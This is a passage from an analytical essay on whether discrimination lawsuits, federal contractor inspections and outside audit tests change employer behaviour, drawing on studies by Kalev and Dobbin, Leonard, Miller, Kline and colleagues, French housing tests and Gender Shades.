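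Retaliation could explain the losses in small firms, where one departure can sharply reduce a group's share of management. The smallest quarter of firms in Knight and colleagues' sample had 338 employees on average. If 9 percent of them were managers, as in the sample's average workplace, such a firm would have about 30 managers, including on average fewer than one Black man. If a firm's only Black male manager sues and is then pushed out, or leaves because of how the firm treated a colleague who sued, Black men's share of its management falls to zero.

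### Payouts, publicity and court orders

*For Law and Markets* (Hirsh and Cha, 2018) examines which features of a case lead to change, using 171 high-profile race and sex discrimination suits that publicly traded companies settled between 1997 and 2007. White women, Black women and Black men gained access to management after cases that lowered the company's share price, attracted national news coverage or required policy changes. Their access did not improve after cases with expensive payouts, and sometimes it declined.

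The companies that paid the most may have had the worst records and the most stubborn managers, and would then have improved less whatever they paid, so the result doesn't show that payouts do harm. Still, if money were the main reason employers changed, the expensive cases should show some gain. The lack of one fits the earlier arithmetic on firms that have already paid.

A fall in the share price could give such a firm a reason to change, because it affects the executives who own shares and options. But the falls are usually tiny. Dougal and colleagues found that in the five days around the filing of a suit, a company's shares lost an average of about 0.05 percent relative to the market. The loss was about 0.15 percent for a company's first suit and averaged close to zero for companies that had already faced eleven or more. The typical loss in market value was $1.1 million, which may be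 little more than the expected cost of lawyers and a settlement.

Two decades earlier, Michael Selmi's *The Price of Discrimination* (2003) examined large class actions and found that neither the suits nor their settlements generally moved share prices. The two findings are compatible, since a change of 0.05% is hard to detect without thousands of cases. The gains Hirsh and Cha found after a fall in the share price may therefore come from a minority of suits that contained unusually bad news.

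Selmi also studied what happened inside Texaco, Home Depot and Denny's. He concluded that class actions rarely brought meaningful benefits to the workers in the class, and that even substantial damages were too small to affect a large corporation. In his view, the cases had become private claims for money, with little public oversight of what the company did next. He proposed higher damages and public monitoring of settlements. Monitoring looks more promising than higher damages, given Hirsh and Cha's results on payouts, although none of these studies tested it separately.

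Selmi's *Sex Discrimination in the Nineties, Seventies Style* gives an example of how little employers' arguments had changed. In 1973 the EEOC sued Sears for keeping women out of the departments that paid commission. Nearly thirty years later, women sued Wal-Mart for putting them in jobs with no prospect of promotion. Both companies answered that women preferred the jobs they had and were not interested in management. Wal-Mart evidently had not taken the Sears suit as a warning, though the example can't show whether Sears itself changed.

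Companies that face one suit tend to face more. After allowing for size and other characteristics, Dougal and colleagues attribute about 56 percent of the variation in suits to lasting differences between firms. Hiring a chief executive from outside did not reduce the number of suits, and losing stock analysts when brokerages closed had no clear effect either. These results suggest that investors and new leaders do little to solve the problem. They are weaker evidence of what the suits achieve, because the same companies might have behaved worse had they not been sued.

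Court-ordered policy changes seem to have more effect than money, though they range from posting a notice to replacing the way a company decides promotions. *Mandating Change* (Hirsh and Cha, 2017) compared different kinds of orders in about 500 high-profile cases that ended between 1996 and 2008, and found that policies designed to reduce bias expanded opportunities. The outcome measured is again the makeup of management, and judges may choose stronger orders for companies that seem ready to carry them out. Orders to repair an algorithm are more recent and much rarer.

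Workers may now find it harder to bring the biggest cases. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let the women suing Wal-Mart proceed as one nationwide class. Selmi and Sylvia Tsakos found that workers have since struggled with class actions over subjective decisions, but judged the ruling's overall effect modest so far, according to a review of their research in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Nearly all the suits in the workforce studies predate the ruling.

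### Before and after the settlement

Kalev and Dobbin summarize a study by Sheryl Skaggs (2001) that followed supermarket workforces from 1983 to 1998. In federal court districts with progressive judges, supermarkets moved more women and Latinos into management after being sued. Lawsuits had little effect in other districts. Skaggs found no gain for African Americans in that study, but her later work on the industry found one in the year after a suit was filed.

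After a settlement or award, however, the share of women managers at the sued supermarkets fell. Skaggs found the same reversal at rival supermarkets, which had promoted more women while a suit was pending nearby. Once the suit ended in a payment, the rivals' shares of women and African American managers fell.

Employers may behave better while a court is deciding how much they owe, or while they wonder whether they will be sued next, and then relax. That pattern is consistent with the repair condition for a firm that cares only about money. It is also a simpler explanation than retaliation, which could account for what happened at the supermarket that had to pay but is less plausible at its rivals, since nobody had sued them.

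Rivals of a sued firm had reason to worry about being sued themselves. Lucky Stores, a California chain, agreed to pay $107.25 million to settle a sex discrimination class action, after several other retailers in the area had made multimillion-dollar settlements. Supermarket News, a trade paper, called the Lucky settlement the industry's biggest wake-up call and warned that any company overlooking women for management risked the same. If rivals respond to such warnings, studies that measure change only at the sued firm will miss part of the benefit. They may also understate the effect on that firm, because the rivals they use for comparison are changing too.

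### Can suits make protected workers look risky?

John Donohue and Peter Siegelman (1991) argued that lawsuits had become less useful to the workers they were meant to protect. According to Kalev and Dobbin, Donohue and Siegelman saw the suits of the 1970s as rare but effective, because those suits ended the most blatant practices. Later suits were more common but did less, because the worst employers had already changed and because workers increasingly sued over being fired rather than over being turned down for a job.

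An employer that considers only the risk of lawsuits can have a reason to reject a woman, because hiring her exposes it to a suit if it later fires her. Suppose a suit costs the employer $100,000. If one in 10,000 rejected women sues, each rejection costs $10 on average. If the employer later fires 10 percent of the women it hires, and one in 200 of those fired sues, each hire costs $50 on average.

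Of the complaints from 1999 to 2018 that Dougal and colleagues read, 50 percent involved a termination and only 3 percent involved hiring. Most of the pressure from private suits therefore concerns people who already work for the company, whereas a faulty résumé screener harms applicants who are never hired.

It is harder to say whether employers avoid protected workers for this reason. Kalev and Dobbin's main result is evidence against this, since women and Black workers gained share in management as suits accumulated. The losses among Black managers after some first suits are consistent with avoidance, but also with retaliation. The share of managers is also a poor test, because an employer could promote the women it already has while turning away more female applicants.

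Employers sometimes change their hiring out of legal caution alone. The Supreme Court's ruling restricting the use of race in college admissions did not apply to employers. Columbia Business School's *SCOTUS admissions policy becomes hiring policy* reports a survey of 505 human resources professionals over the following year. Many were unsure or mistaken about the ruling's scope, and employers changed their hiring practices as a precaution. Employers that misjudge the law in this way could also overestimate the risk of hiring someone who might sue.

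The Americans with Disabilities Act provides a more direct test, because it gave one group new rights at a known date. *Consequences of Employment Protection?* (Acemoglu and Angrist 2001) found that employment fell sharply among disabled men, and among disabled women under 40, after the act took effect. It fell more in states where workers filed more charges under the act, as one would expect if employers feared suits. But the act also makes employers pay for reasonable accommodations, such as special equipment, and that expense alone could have discouraged hiring. Hiring a woman or a Black applicant involves no such expense, so any avoidance caused by race and sex discrimination suits is probably weaker.

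## Did government inspections work better than lawsuits?

A lawsuit starts with a worker who suspects discrimination, and most suits come from workers who already have the job. In a compliance review, OFCCP officials could ask for an employer's records without a complaint, so in principle they could find a hiring test that rejected too many women even if none of those women knew about it.

### How a review worked

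Executive Order 11246 required a firm with at least 50 employees and a federal contract worth at least $50,000 to write an affirmative action plan for each of its workplaces, including those that did no work on the contract, and to update it every year. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) describes what went into a plan. The firm compared the share of women and minorities in each group of jobs with their share of the qualified workers it could reasonably recruit. If women held 4 of a factory's 100 technician jobs but made up 15 percent of qualified technicians in the area, the plan had to record the shortfall, set a numerical goal and a timetable for reducing it, and explain how the factory would do so. The firm had to make a good-faith effort to reach the goal, which the rules distinguished from a quota.

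The OFCCP began a review by picking a workplace and notifying it. The workplace sent in its affirmative action plan and figures on applicants, hires, promotions and departures for each group. (An official would need the same kind of figures to work out how often a résumé screener passes women and men.) Officers checked these records at their desks and could visit the workplace to go through its personnel files if something looked wrong. Under eCFR's *Compliance evaluations*, a review covers the contractor's practices, its written plan and "the results of the affirmative action efforts", so a well-written plan was not supposed to be enough.

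The officers asked for a letter of commitment when a violation was minor and negotiated a conciliation agreement when it was major. The agreement could include new hiring practices and back pay. In 2004, settlements brought $34.5 million to more than 9,000 workers, an average of less than $4,000 each. If a firm would not settle, the government could order it to explain why it should keep its contracts and, as a last step, bar it from government contracts.

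The government rarely barred companies from contracts. By 2001 it had debarred 43 companies, out of more than 500,000 that had held contracts since 1972. About 60 percent of the 43 were later reinstated, typically after less than ten months. A contractor that stood to lose $100 million from debarment, and assumed its risk was average, would have put its expected loss at less than $9,000. But about half of the debarred companies had refused to write a plan or hand over their data, so the threat was probably most useful for making firms share their records.

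Leonard (1984), in *What Promises Are Worth*, suggests that firms under review also feared a Title VII suit, which would have cost them much more. If so, some of the effect of inspections depended on the threat of lawsuits.

### Early reviews and later ones

Kalev and Dobbin's study measured the effects of both suits and reviews in the same 814 workplaces from 1971 to 2002. About a third had been through at least one review. The table shows how the log odds of each group's share of management changed after a first review, with establishment and year fixed effects.

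| Decade of first review | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 0.296 | 0.162 | 0.249 |
| 1980s | 0.075 | −0.039 | 0.045 |
| 1990s | 0.048 | 0.031 | 0.020 |

The three estimates for the 1970s are statistically significant, and so is the small one for white women in the 1980s. The other five could easily be due to chance.

A first review in the 1970s raised white women's odds of holding a management job by about 34 percent (e^0.296 ≈ 1.34). In a workplace where they held 15 percent of management jobs, their share would rise to 19.2 percent. (Kalev and Dobbin report 18 percent, but their own formula gives 19.2.) Black men's share would rise from 2 percent to about 2.6 percent. By the same model's estimates, matching the gain for either group would take more than a dozen lawsuits.

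The gains from 1970s reviews also lasted. Kalev and Dobbin estimated the effect of these reviews separately for each decade. For white women, the estimate was 0.254 in the 1970s, 0.288 in the 1980s and 0.313 in the 1990s. For Black men, it stayed at about 0.22. After a first review in the 1980s, both groups made smaller gains in that decade, and neither gain was still significant in the 1990s.

Kalev and Dobbin's explanation is that the inspectors of the 1970s got firms to change their routines for recruiting, hiring and promoting people. A firm that has rewritten its promotion procedure will probably keep using the new one after the inspectors leave, whereas the fear of a lawsuit fades unless someone sues again.

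This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kalev and Dobbin observed that the gains lasted and inferred that routines had changed. A 1995 survey by Konrad and Linnehan, which they cite, found that employers who had faced reviews took more steps to recruit women and minorities. But Kalev and Dobbin's model already controls for written hiring rules, diversity programs and affirmative action plans. If changed routines produced the gains, either they were routines the model leaves out, or employers made better use of the ones it includes.

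The 1970s estimates also rest on few workplaces. Only 4.5 percent of the 18,474 yearly observations, or about 830, come from workplaces after a first review in the 1970s. These observations probably cover a few dozen workplaces, and only those with reports from before the review help measure the change. The margin of error is wide, so white women's share in the example could have risen to anywhere from about 17 to 21 percent.

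Later reviews also did some good. The model also includes the number of reviews at each workplace, counting the first. Each review added 0.031 for Black women and 0.033 for Black men, regardless of the decade. Kalev and Dobbin had to guess the dates of repeat reviews, as they did with repeat suits, so these figures are rough. They still suggest that the table understates how much reviews in the 1980s and 1990s helped Black managers.

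### Inspectors in the wrong places

A much larger comparison shows a similar pattern in the 1970s. Leonard (1990), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action Regulation and Equal Employment Law on Black Employment*, used reports from 68,690 workplaces with more than 16 million employees in 1974 and 1980. Black men's share of jobs rose from 5.8 to 6.7 percent at contractors and from 5.3 to 5.9 percent at other firms. After allowing for size, growth, industry and region, Leonard estimates that Black male employment grew faster at contractors than at non-contractors, by 0.62 percent a year at contractors without a review and 1.91 percent a year at those with one. Over six years, that amounts to about 4 extra Black men for every 100 initially employed at contractors without a review, and about 12 at those with one.

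Leonard found little gain for white women, but Kalev and Dobbin found that they gained about as much as Black men from a first review. Leonard's main estimates cover all jobs, while Kalev and Dobbin looked only at management.

The inspectors got these results without targeting the firms with the smallest shares of minority workers. Among nearly 8,000 defense contractor workplaces, they reviewed 11 percent of those that employed no Black men and 30 percent of those where Black men held between 10 and 20 percent of the jobs. The government had formal systems for identifying firms with few minority workers, but officials told Leonard that they never really used them and instead went to the largest and fastest-growing firms.

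The problem seems to have persisted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the OFCCP ran its reviews in *Strengthening Oversight Could Improve Federal Contractor Nondiscrimination Compliance* (2016). GAO concluded that the OFCCP's methods for choosing which contractors to review may have missed the riskiest ones, according to *OFCCP Did Not Show It Adequately Enforced EEO Requirements on Federal Construction Contracts* (2020), a report by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General.

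Poor targeting weakens enforcement but makes its effects easier to measure. If inspectors had gone after the worst employers, some of the later improvement might have been an ordinary recovery from an unusually bad year. This is less of a concern because inspectors paid little attention to a firm's record. Firm growth is a bigger concern, because growing firms have more vacancies to fill with new kinds of workers. Leonard adjusts for growth, though perhaps not completely.

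### Promises that firms broke

Some critics called the goals in the plans disguised quotas, while others called them worthless. To test these claims, Leonard used government files on workplaces reviewed in consecutive years and compared each goal with what the workplace did next.

The average workplace had 55 Black men in 1975, promised 61 for 1976 and ended up with 54. It also missed its goals for white women and every other minority group. It had promised to grow slightly but shrank from 990 employees to 963. White men held 63 percent of the jobs but accounted for 78 percent of the losses. That is unusual in a downturn, when employers tend to lay off women and minorities first because they have less seniority. So the minority share of jobs rose even though the number of minority employees fell short of the goals.

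Firms that promised more also did more, though far less than they promised. A workplace's goal predicted its later workforce better than its past record did. For Black men, 11 extra points of promised growth went with about one extra point of actual growth.

This rules out quotas, but it doesn't prove that the goals caused the hiring. A firm that already intended to hire more Black workers would promise more and then do it. Leonard doubts that this fully explains the result, because reviewed firms also did better than unreviewed ones. But inspectors' pressure in individual cases had little measurable effect on either the goals or the hiring. A year later, the 122 workplaces that signed conciliation agreements and the 24 that received show-cause notices had done no better than workplaces without them. Inspectors may have used these tools on the most stubborn firms, which would hide some of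 the tools' effect. Leonard later described the policy as effective overall, though its individual parts were not.

That makes it hard to say which part of a review to copy. The gap between reviewed and unreviewed contractors is decent evidence that inspections helped, but the evidence that they helped because of goal-setting is weaker.

### Why did later reviews do less?

The most obvious explanation is the Reagan administration's changes to enforcement. It halved the OFCCP's staff but increased the number of reviews, according to Leonard by doing more of them from a desk. Figures collected by Kalev and Dobbin show that 4,336 people received back pay in 1980 and 499 did in 1986. The government debarred thirteen contractors in fiscal years 1977 to 1980, and only four in the next five years. In terms of the repair condition, a contractor was more likely to be inspected, but the inspection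 was less likely to find anything and the sanction was smaller.

Contractors responded quickly. Before 1980, a contractor that expanded its whole workforce by 10 percent could be expected to employ 17 percent more Black men, compared with 12 percent more at a non-contractor. After 1980, the figures were 10 percent for contractors and 11 percent for non-contractors.

Another possible explanation is that early reviews ended the worst practices and left later inspectors with less to fix. That would explain why contractors stopped pulling ahead, but not why they fell behind. If employers had run out of bad practices, the effect of each additional lawsuit would probably have shrunk in the same way, but it didn't. The comparison with lawsuits isn't decisive, because suits and inspections can reach different practices.

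The firms inspected in the 1970s may also have differed from those inspected later. Inspectors favored large workplaces, so the ones they reached first were probably bigger and more dependent on government work. Kalev and Dobbin's sample contains only workplaces that survived into the 1990s, and the dates of first reviews come from what personnel managers said in 2002. Of the managers who reported a review, 18 percent couldn't date the first one. A workplace whose manager could still date a review from 1975 had perhaps taken equal opportunity seriously ever since. Fixed effects can't remove a difference in how firms responded to inspection.

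Weaker enforcement seems the best explanation for the drop, mainly because the change was so abrupt. The size of the effect in the 1970s is less certain. The effect did not return under Bill Clinton, a friendlier president. The OFCCP debarred seven contractors in three years of his presidency, but in 1996 it still had only 835 staff, about half the 1978 number, and Kalev and Dobbin found no significant effect from first reviews in the 1990s.

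### After the contract ends

*The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (Kurtulus, 2015) found that minorities' and women's shares of a firm's workforce grew most in the first four years after it won a government contract. Their shares stayed up after the firm stopped being a contractor and inspectors could no longer return, as we would expect if the program had changed the firm's routines. The gains were fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s.

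Miller followed workplaces from 1978 to 2004 as their firms became contractors and later stopped being contractors. The Black share of employees was flat before the first contract and began to rise as soon as that contract started. After five years, it had risen by about 0.8 percentage points from a base of about 13.5 percent. In the five years after the last contract, it rose by another 0.8 points.

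Firms that later won another contract kept up their gains no better than firms that didn't, so hope of another contract probably doesn't explain why the gains lasted. Miller suggests that the rules pushed employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as trained personnel staff, job tests and contacts with schools, and that employers kept using these because they worked. If so, some firms had been passing over good workers and gained by stopping, which is encouraging for anyone who wants lasting fixes. But Miller can't rule out other explanations, such as new Black employees referring their friends.

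These results seem to conflict with Leonard's finding that contractors fell behind after 1980. Part of the reason may be that the firms without contracts included former contractors that had kept their gains. If the rules raise the Black share by two points, and half of the firms without a contract are former contractors that kept that increase, comparing firms with and without contracts will show a gain of only one point. Miller argues that earlier studies understated the program's effect for this reason.

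Miller's estimates cover the whole program, including the plans and record-keeping, so they provide little evidence about inspections in particular. Few contractors were inspected. In 1976 the agencies reviewed 11 percent of contractors, and the Defense Department reviewed 24 percent of its own. Miller puts the share reviewed in 2004 at about 1 percent of workplaces, although GAO's later count of about 200,000 covered workplaces would make it closer to 3 percent.

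More recent evidence is discouraging. Between 2000 and 2014, neither winning a government contract nor having to write a plan had a detectable effect on the minority share of a firm's workforce or on its hiring. Randomly assigned audits made no measurable difference either. Because the audits were random, prior differences between firms are unlikely to explain that result, which gives a strong reason to doubt that light inspections do much. These results don't show whether the tougher inspections of the 1970s worked.

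### What one president could cancel

Only Congress can repeal Title VII, because it is a statute, but Executive Order 11246 rested on the president's power over federal contracts, so any later president could change or revoke it. Reagan's cabinet debated removing numerical goals from the order, and his Labor Department proposed cutting the number of companies that had to submit plans from about 16,767 to 4,143. Both ideas failed, but his administration was able to cut staff and sanctions without a new order.

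President Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, and within days the Labor Department stopped its investigations under it. Its replacement, Executive Order 14173, requires contractors to certify that they run no diversity programs that violate anti-discrimination law. A false certification can expose them to triple damages under the False Claims Act, potentially a much larger penalty than any most contractors faced from the OFCCP. The government can still use contracts to influence how firms treat their workers, but the new order does so for a different purpose.

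Two requirements for contractors survived the revocation because Congress had passed them as statutes. Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 requires contractors to take affirmative action for people with disabilities, and a 1974 act does the same for certain veterans. Neither covers race or sex. If a contractor's résumé screener marks down women, the contractor now faces a charge at the EEOC or a private suit, like any other employer.

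Courts have been steadier, since the small gain from each additional suit did not depend much on who was president. But Dobbin and Kalev call court enforcement largely a disaster, because many plaintiffs lose their jobs and most settlements bring token payments. Courts also change with politics, but more slowly. In his first term, Trump appointed three Supreme Court justices and 54 federal appeals judges, all for life.

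Inspectors' power to review contractors for race and sex discrimination came from an executive order, which was revoked in 2025. A statute would have protected that power from revocation, but it would not have protected the reviews from the cuts of the 1980s, which halved the inspection staff while the order was still in force.

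## Can an outside test make a firm stop discriminating?

Private testers never depended on an executive order. Audit studies compare the replies that matched applicants receive, and researchers have mostly used them to measure discrimination across a whole market. To change one firm's behavior, someone has to show that that firm discriminates and then give it a reason to stop.

### 83,000 applications to 108 employers

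Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), applied for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American employers, which together had about 15 million workers. They aimed for 125 vacancies at each employer, every one in a different county, so that a single prejudiced manager couldn't dominate the result. Most vacancies received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Work history, schooling and age varied at random.

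They sent 83,643 applications. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Had both rates been 25.1 percent, employers would have contacted nearly 900 more of the applicants with Black names.

A fifth of the firms accounted for nearly half of those lost replies. If each firm received about the same number of applications, the gap averaged about five percentage points at that fifth and less than one and a half at the rest. Men and women heard back equally often on average because some employers favored men and others favored women. An average for the whole market would have hidden these opposing preferences and the concentration of lost replies at certain firms.

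The racial gap was smaller at federal contractors, which fits Miller's finding that contracts raised the Black share of a firm's workforce. It was also much smaller at firms whose replies came from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that a central personnel office treats applicants more evenly than local managers do. The gap varied little by which outside company ran a firm's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between firms. These are correlations, though, and an audit study can show that a firm treats Black applicants worse but not which of its practices is responsible.

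### Why two points is hard to prove at one firm

The average firm in the experiment received about 770 applications, or 387 from each group. If a share p of n applicants in each group hears back, chance alone produces a typical error in the gap (the standard error) of

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 24 percent and n at 387, that is 3.1 points. A fair employer could easily show a two-point gap by luck.

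Sending both applications in a pair to the same vacancy makes the comparison more precise, because reply rates vary widely between vacancies. The standard error for all 108 firms together was 0.17 points. An average firm had 1/108 of the applications, so its standard error should be about √108, or 10.4, times as large, or 1.8 points. Statisticians usually want a gap to be about twice its standard error before they believe it, so the gap at a typical firm would have to be about 3.5 points. Testers would have to send one firm roughly 4,200 applications to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 2.1 points.

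Testing many firms at once creates another problem. If none of the 108 discriminated and each faced the usual 5 percent test, about five would fail it by bad luck. Kline and colleagues therefore controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of innocent firms among those on the final list. Suppose they had used a stricter test that a fair firm fails only 1 percent of the time. Even if all 108 firms were fair, only about one would fail. If 23 fail, about one of the 23 is probably there by chance, which is less than 5 percent of the list. (Their actual method also estimates how many of the 108 are fair, which allows a somewhat looser test.)

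They identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, with the false discovery rate held to 5 percent, so about 22 of the 23 should be real discriminators. Together, the 23 firms accounted for nearly 40 percent of the lost replies. The same method identified only one firm as discriminating against men and none as discriminating against women, although other tests showed that some firms in the sample did favor men.

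A list like this would have helped the inspectors of the 1970s, who went to the largest and fastest-growing contractors instead of the ones with the worst records. But a court has to decide about one employer, and the 5 percent error rate describes the list as a whole. Kline and colleagues are unsure whether their statistics alone would be enough to win a Title VII case, but expect them to help investigators decide where to look for more evidence.

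### What happened to the firms they named

Kline, Rose and Walters withheld the employers' names in 2022, but their 2024 paper, *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded 97 of the employers and named them. On average, employers in the fake-resume experiment contacted white applicants 9.5 percent more often than Black applicants, according to WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*. The figure was 43 percent at AutoNation, a car retailer, and 33 percent at Genuine Parts, which sells NAPA car parts.

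About a month later, the Legal Defense Fund (2024), a civil rights group, asked the EEOC to investigate both companies. Around the same time, someone filed a charge accusing Genuine Parts of failing to recruit and hire Black candidates. The EEOC's investigation continued under the Trump administration. In early 2026 the agency asked a federal court in Texas to enforce a subpoena against the company, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta Fortune 500 firm faces probe into potential racial discrimination* (2026). In a resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, shareholders also cited the report card and asked Genuine Parts for figures that would let investors judge its diversity efforts.

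Naming the company therefore made an investigation more likely, which raises p in the repair condition. But nearly two years after the report card, the EEOC was still going to court for information. None of this shows whether Genuine Parts now treats Black applicants better. To find out, someone would have to send the company about a thousand more applications, and even then only a large improvement could be distinguished from chance.

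### Can a tester sue?

Testers can sometimes take a firm to court themselves. In the leading American case, *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a Black tester asked about apartments near Richmond, Virginia, and the company told her that none were available. It told a white tester that it had some. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about whether a home is available, so the Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even though she never intended to rent. The white tester could not sue on that ground because the company had told that tester the truth.

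Title VII does not similarly guarantee truthful information about jobs. In 2000 a federal appeals court in Chicago let two employment testers sue in *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services*, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether testers can sue under Title VII, and Kline and colleagues call their legal standing unresolved. The Court has also become warier of *Havens*. In 2024 it called the decision "an unusual case" and refused to let a group of doctors rely on it to challenge the approval of an abortion drug.

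The applicants in Kline and colleagues' experiment were fictitious, so none of them could sue. Testing a screening model with invented résumés also produces no victim who can sue. EEOC commissioners don't need a victim to file a charge, and one of them may have filed the Genuine Parts charge, which describes no specific incident. But commissioners averaged only 13 charges a year from 2016 to 2019.

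French law is more favorable to testers. France's highest court of appeal accepted a test as evidence in a criminal discrimination case in 2000, and a 2006 statute confirmed the practice, according to SOS Racisme (2026), the campaign group that ran the test.

### A warning letter to French estate agents

France also produced the most direct evidence on whether a test can change a firm's behavior. For *Test de discrimination dans l'accès au logement selon l'origine* (2019), Chareyron, L'Horty and colleagues worked with the Défenseur des droits, a public ombudsman who handles discrimination complaints, to test 3,260 estate agencies in the 50 largest French urban areas. Two fictitious candidates, one with a French name and one with a North African name, emailed each agency asking to view a flat. The researchers identified 343 agencies, about 10 percent, as likely discriminators and randomly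 divided them into two groups.

The ombudsman sent each agency in one group a letter, addressed to a named person, and a guide to renting without discriminating. In the letter, the ombudsman said that a test had revealed unequal treatment and reminded the agency of the law and the penalties. The ombudsman did not contact the other group. The researchers then tested both groups three more times. The table shows how many percentage points more often the candidate with the French name got a positive reply.

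| Time since the letter | Gap without the letter | Gap with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| 9 months | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 15 months | 11.2 | 9.7 |

After nine months, the gap was 87 percent smaller among agencies that had received the letter. After fifteen months, it was almost as wide as in the other group.

The letter's effect probably wore off between nine and fifteen months after it was sent. Chareyron and colleagues suggest that the rental market may explain the fading. The nine-month test took place in September, when students and others compete for small flats and agencies can be choosier than in March, when the fifteen-month test took place. But agencies that received no letter had nearly the same gap in both tests, so a quieter market can't explain why the gap returned only among agencies that had received one.

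Its size is uncertain too. The 2019 report stresses that, at both three and nine months, the gap was statistically significant without the letter and not with it, but this doesn't establish that the two groups differed from each other. If each group had about 170 agencies and each agency received one pair of emails per round, each gap in the table has a standard error of around four or five points, and the difference between two gaps has a standard error of six or seven. The 3.3-point difference at three months could easily be chance, and the ten-point difference at nine months is suggestive.

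Replies to the North African candidate provide somewhat better evidence. After nine months, 45 percent of the agencies that had received a letter replied positively to him, compared with 28 percent of those that had not, a significant difference. The agencies that had received a letter also replied to the French candidate more often in all three rounds, perhaps because they suspected another test and became more careful about answering all email.

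The 343 agencies may not have discriminated unusually often. In the group that received no letter, the North African candidate got between 18 and 29 percent fewer positive replies than the French one. An earlier study had found a gap of 26.7 percent across the whole French rental market, including private landlords, who tend to discriminate more. The first round probably flagged many agencies by chance, since a few emails are weak evidence about any one agency. The groups are still comparable because the agencies were split at random, but an ombudsman who used the same method to accuse agencies publicly would often be wrong.

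### Phone calls to New York landlords

*Can the Government Deter Discrimination?* (Fang, Guess and Humphreys, 2019) reports a similar experiment, run with New York City's Commission on Human Rights, except that the commission called landlords before anyone had shown that they discriminated. Over 20 months from April 2012, teams of three testers, one white, one Black and one Hispanic, answered Craigslist apartment advertisements. The testers in each team had similar incomes, jobs and credit scores. The experiment included the 653 landlords and brokers who gave all three testers an appointment to see the same apartment.

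Fang and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first received no call. The second received a call from a city employee reminding them of their duties under fair housing law. The third received the same reminder plus a warning of penalties of up to $250,000. The calls came about two hours before the first viewing.

Landlords who had received no call phoned back 21.3 percent of white testers and 14.9 percent of Hispanic testers after the viewing. They offered the apartment to 11.3 percent of white testers and 6.4 percent of Hispanic testers. Black testers also did worse than white testers, but those gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

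The call that mentioned penalties reduced the gap in callbacks between white and Hispanic testers by 6.6 points, which eliminated it. The p-value was 0.056, apparently on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence that the call helped. A two-sided test would roughly double it. The plain reminder had smaller effects that could easily be due to chance, and neither call clearly helped Black testers. The gap between white and Black testers grew slightly after the call about penalties. Once Fang and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons, no effect was statistically significant.

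The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Fang and colleagues estimate a 94 percent probability that the warning about penalties reduced the gap in callbacks for Hispanic testers. They note that the experiment could not reliably detect an effect of around six points, which would have been enough to close the whole gap.

For *Can information help Lakisha and Jamal find housing?* (2021), Murchie, Pang and Schwegman sent landlords a general announcement about fair housing law. Landlords who received it were more likely to answer Black renters a day later and a week later, but the effect faded quickly.

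The French letter may have worked better because of what it told the agencies. About 85 percent of the people in the New York experiment were brokers, who must know fair housing law to get a license, so a reminder gave them little new information. The French agencies learned that someone had tested them and that they had failed. In terms of the repair condition, that should raise a firm's estimate of p much more than a general reminder does. (A day of training for French recruiters, with no such warning, had no significant effect in Challe, Chareyron and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Discrimination Through Training Measures*.)

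The experiments also differed in country, timing and the stage of the rental process they measured. The French letter combined the test result, the legal threat and the guide, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Sending half of the flagged agencies the same letter without the test result would have shown how much the result mattered.

Testing some French real estate agencies has not obviously made the rest discriminate less. In 2025 SOS Racisme contacted 198 agencies while posing as landlords who wanted only "European" tenants. According to AFP's *Almost half of French real estate agents enable racism* (2026), 48 agencies agreed to select tenants that way, and another 48 allowed or encouraged the landlord to do so. These results were neither better nor worse than those of the group's 2019 and 2022 tests, as far as a sample of this size can show.

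### When the results are public

The French letters were private. Publishing a result adds pressure from customers, reporters and investors, which can lead a firm to change even when nobody threatens a penalty.

In May 2007 newspapers reported a study by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers, which found that professional basketball referees called more fouls on players of another race. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), Devin Pope, Price and Wolfers found that the bias continued in the seasons between the original data and the news coverage, then disappeared in the seasons after the coverage. League officials said they had not changed the referees' training or incentives. Pope and colleagues concluded that the referees had probably corrected themselves once they knew about the bias.

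The study had no comparison group, and 2007 was an unusual year for referees. That July the public learned that the FBI was investigating one of them, Tim Donaghy, over betting on games, which put all referees under closer scrutiny. Referees also make every call in front of cameras, and anyone can count the fouls afterwards, while a manager reads résumés without an audience.

The best-known example for AI is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and they named the vendors as IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company behind Face++. Depending on the program, 20.8 to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women were misclassified, compared with less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

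All three vendors released new versions within seven months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.5 to 4.1 percent at Face++, from 34.7 to 17.0 percent at IBM and from 20.8 to 1.5 percent at Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively.

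The named vendors quickly repaired deployed software, but this was not a controlled trial. Buolamwini and Gebru chose which vendors to name, and nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's errors on the same photographs in 2017, so it is unclear whether those two were also improving or had started further behind. Face analysis was improving rapidly, so the named vendors would probably have made some progress anyway. The follow-up also reused the original photographs, which makes it harder to know how far the improvement extended to other faces.

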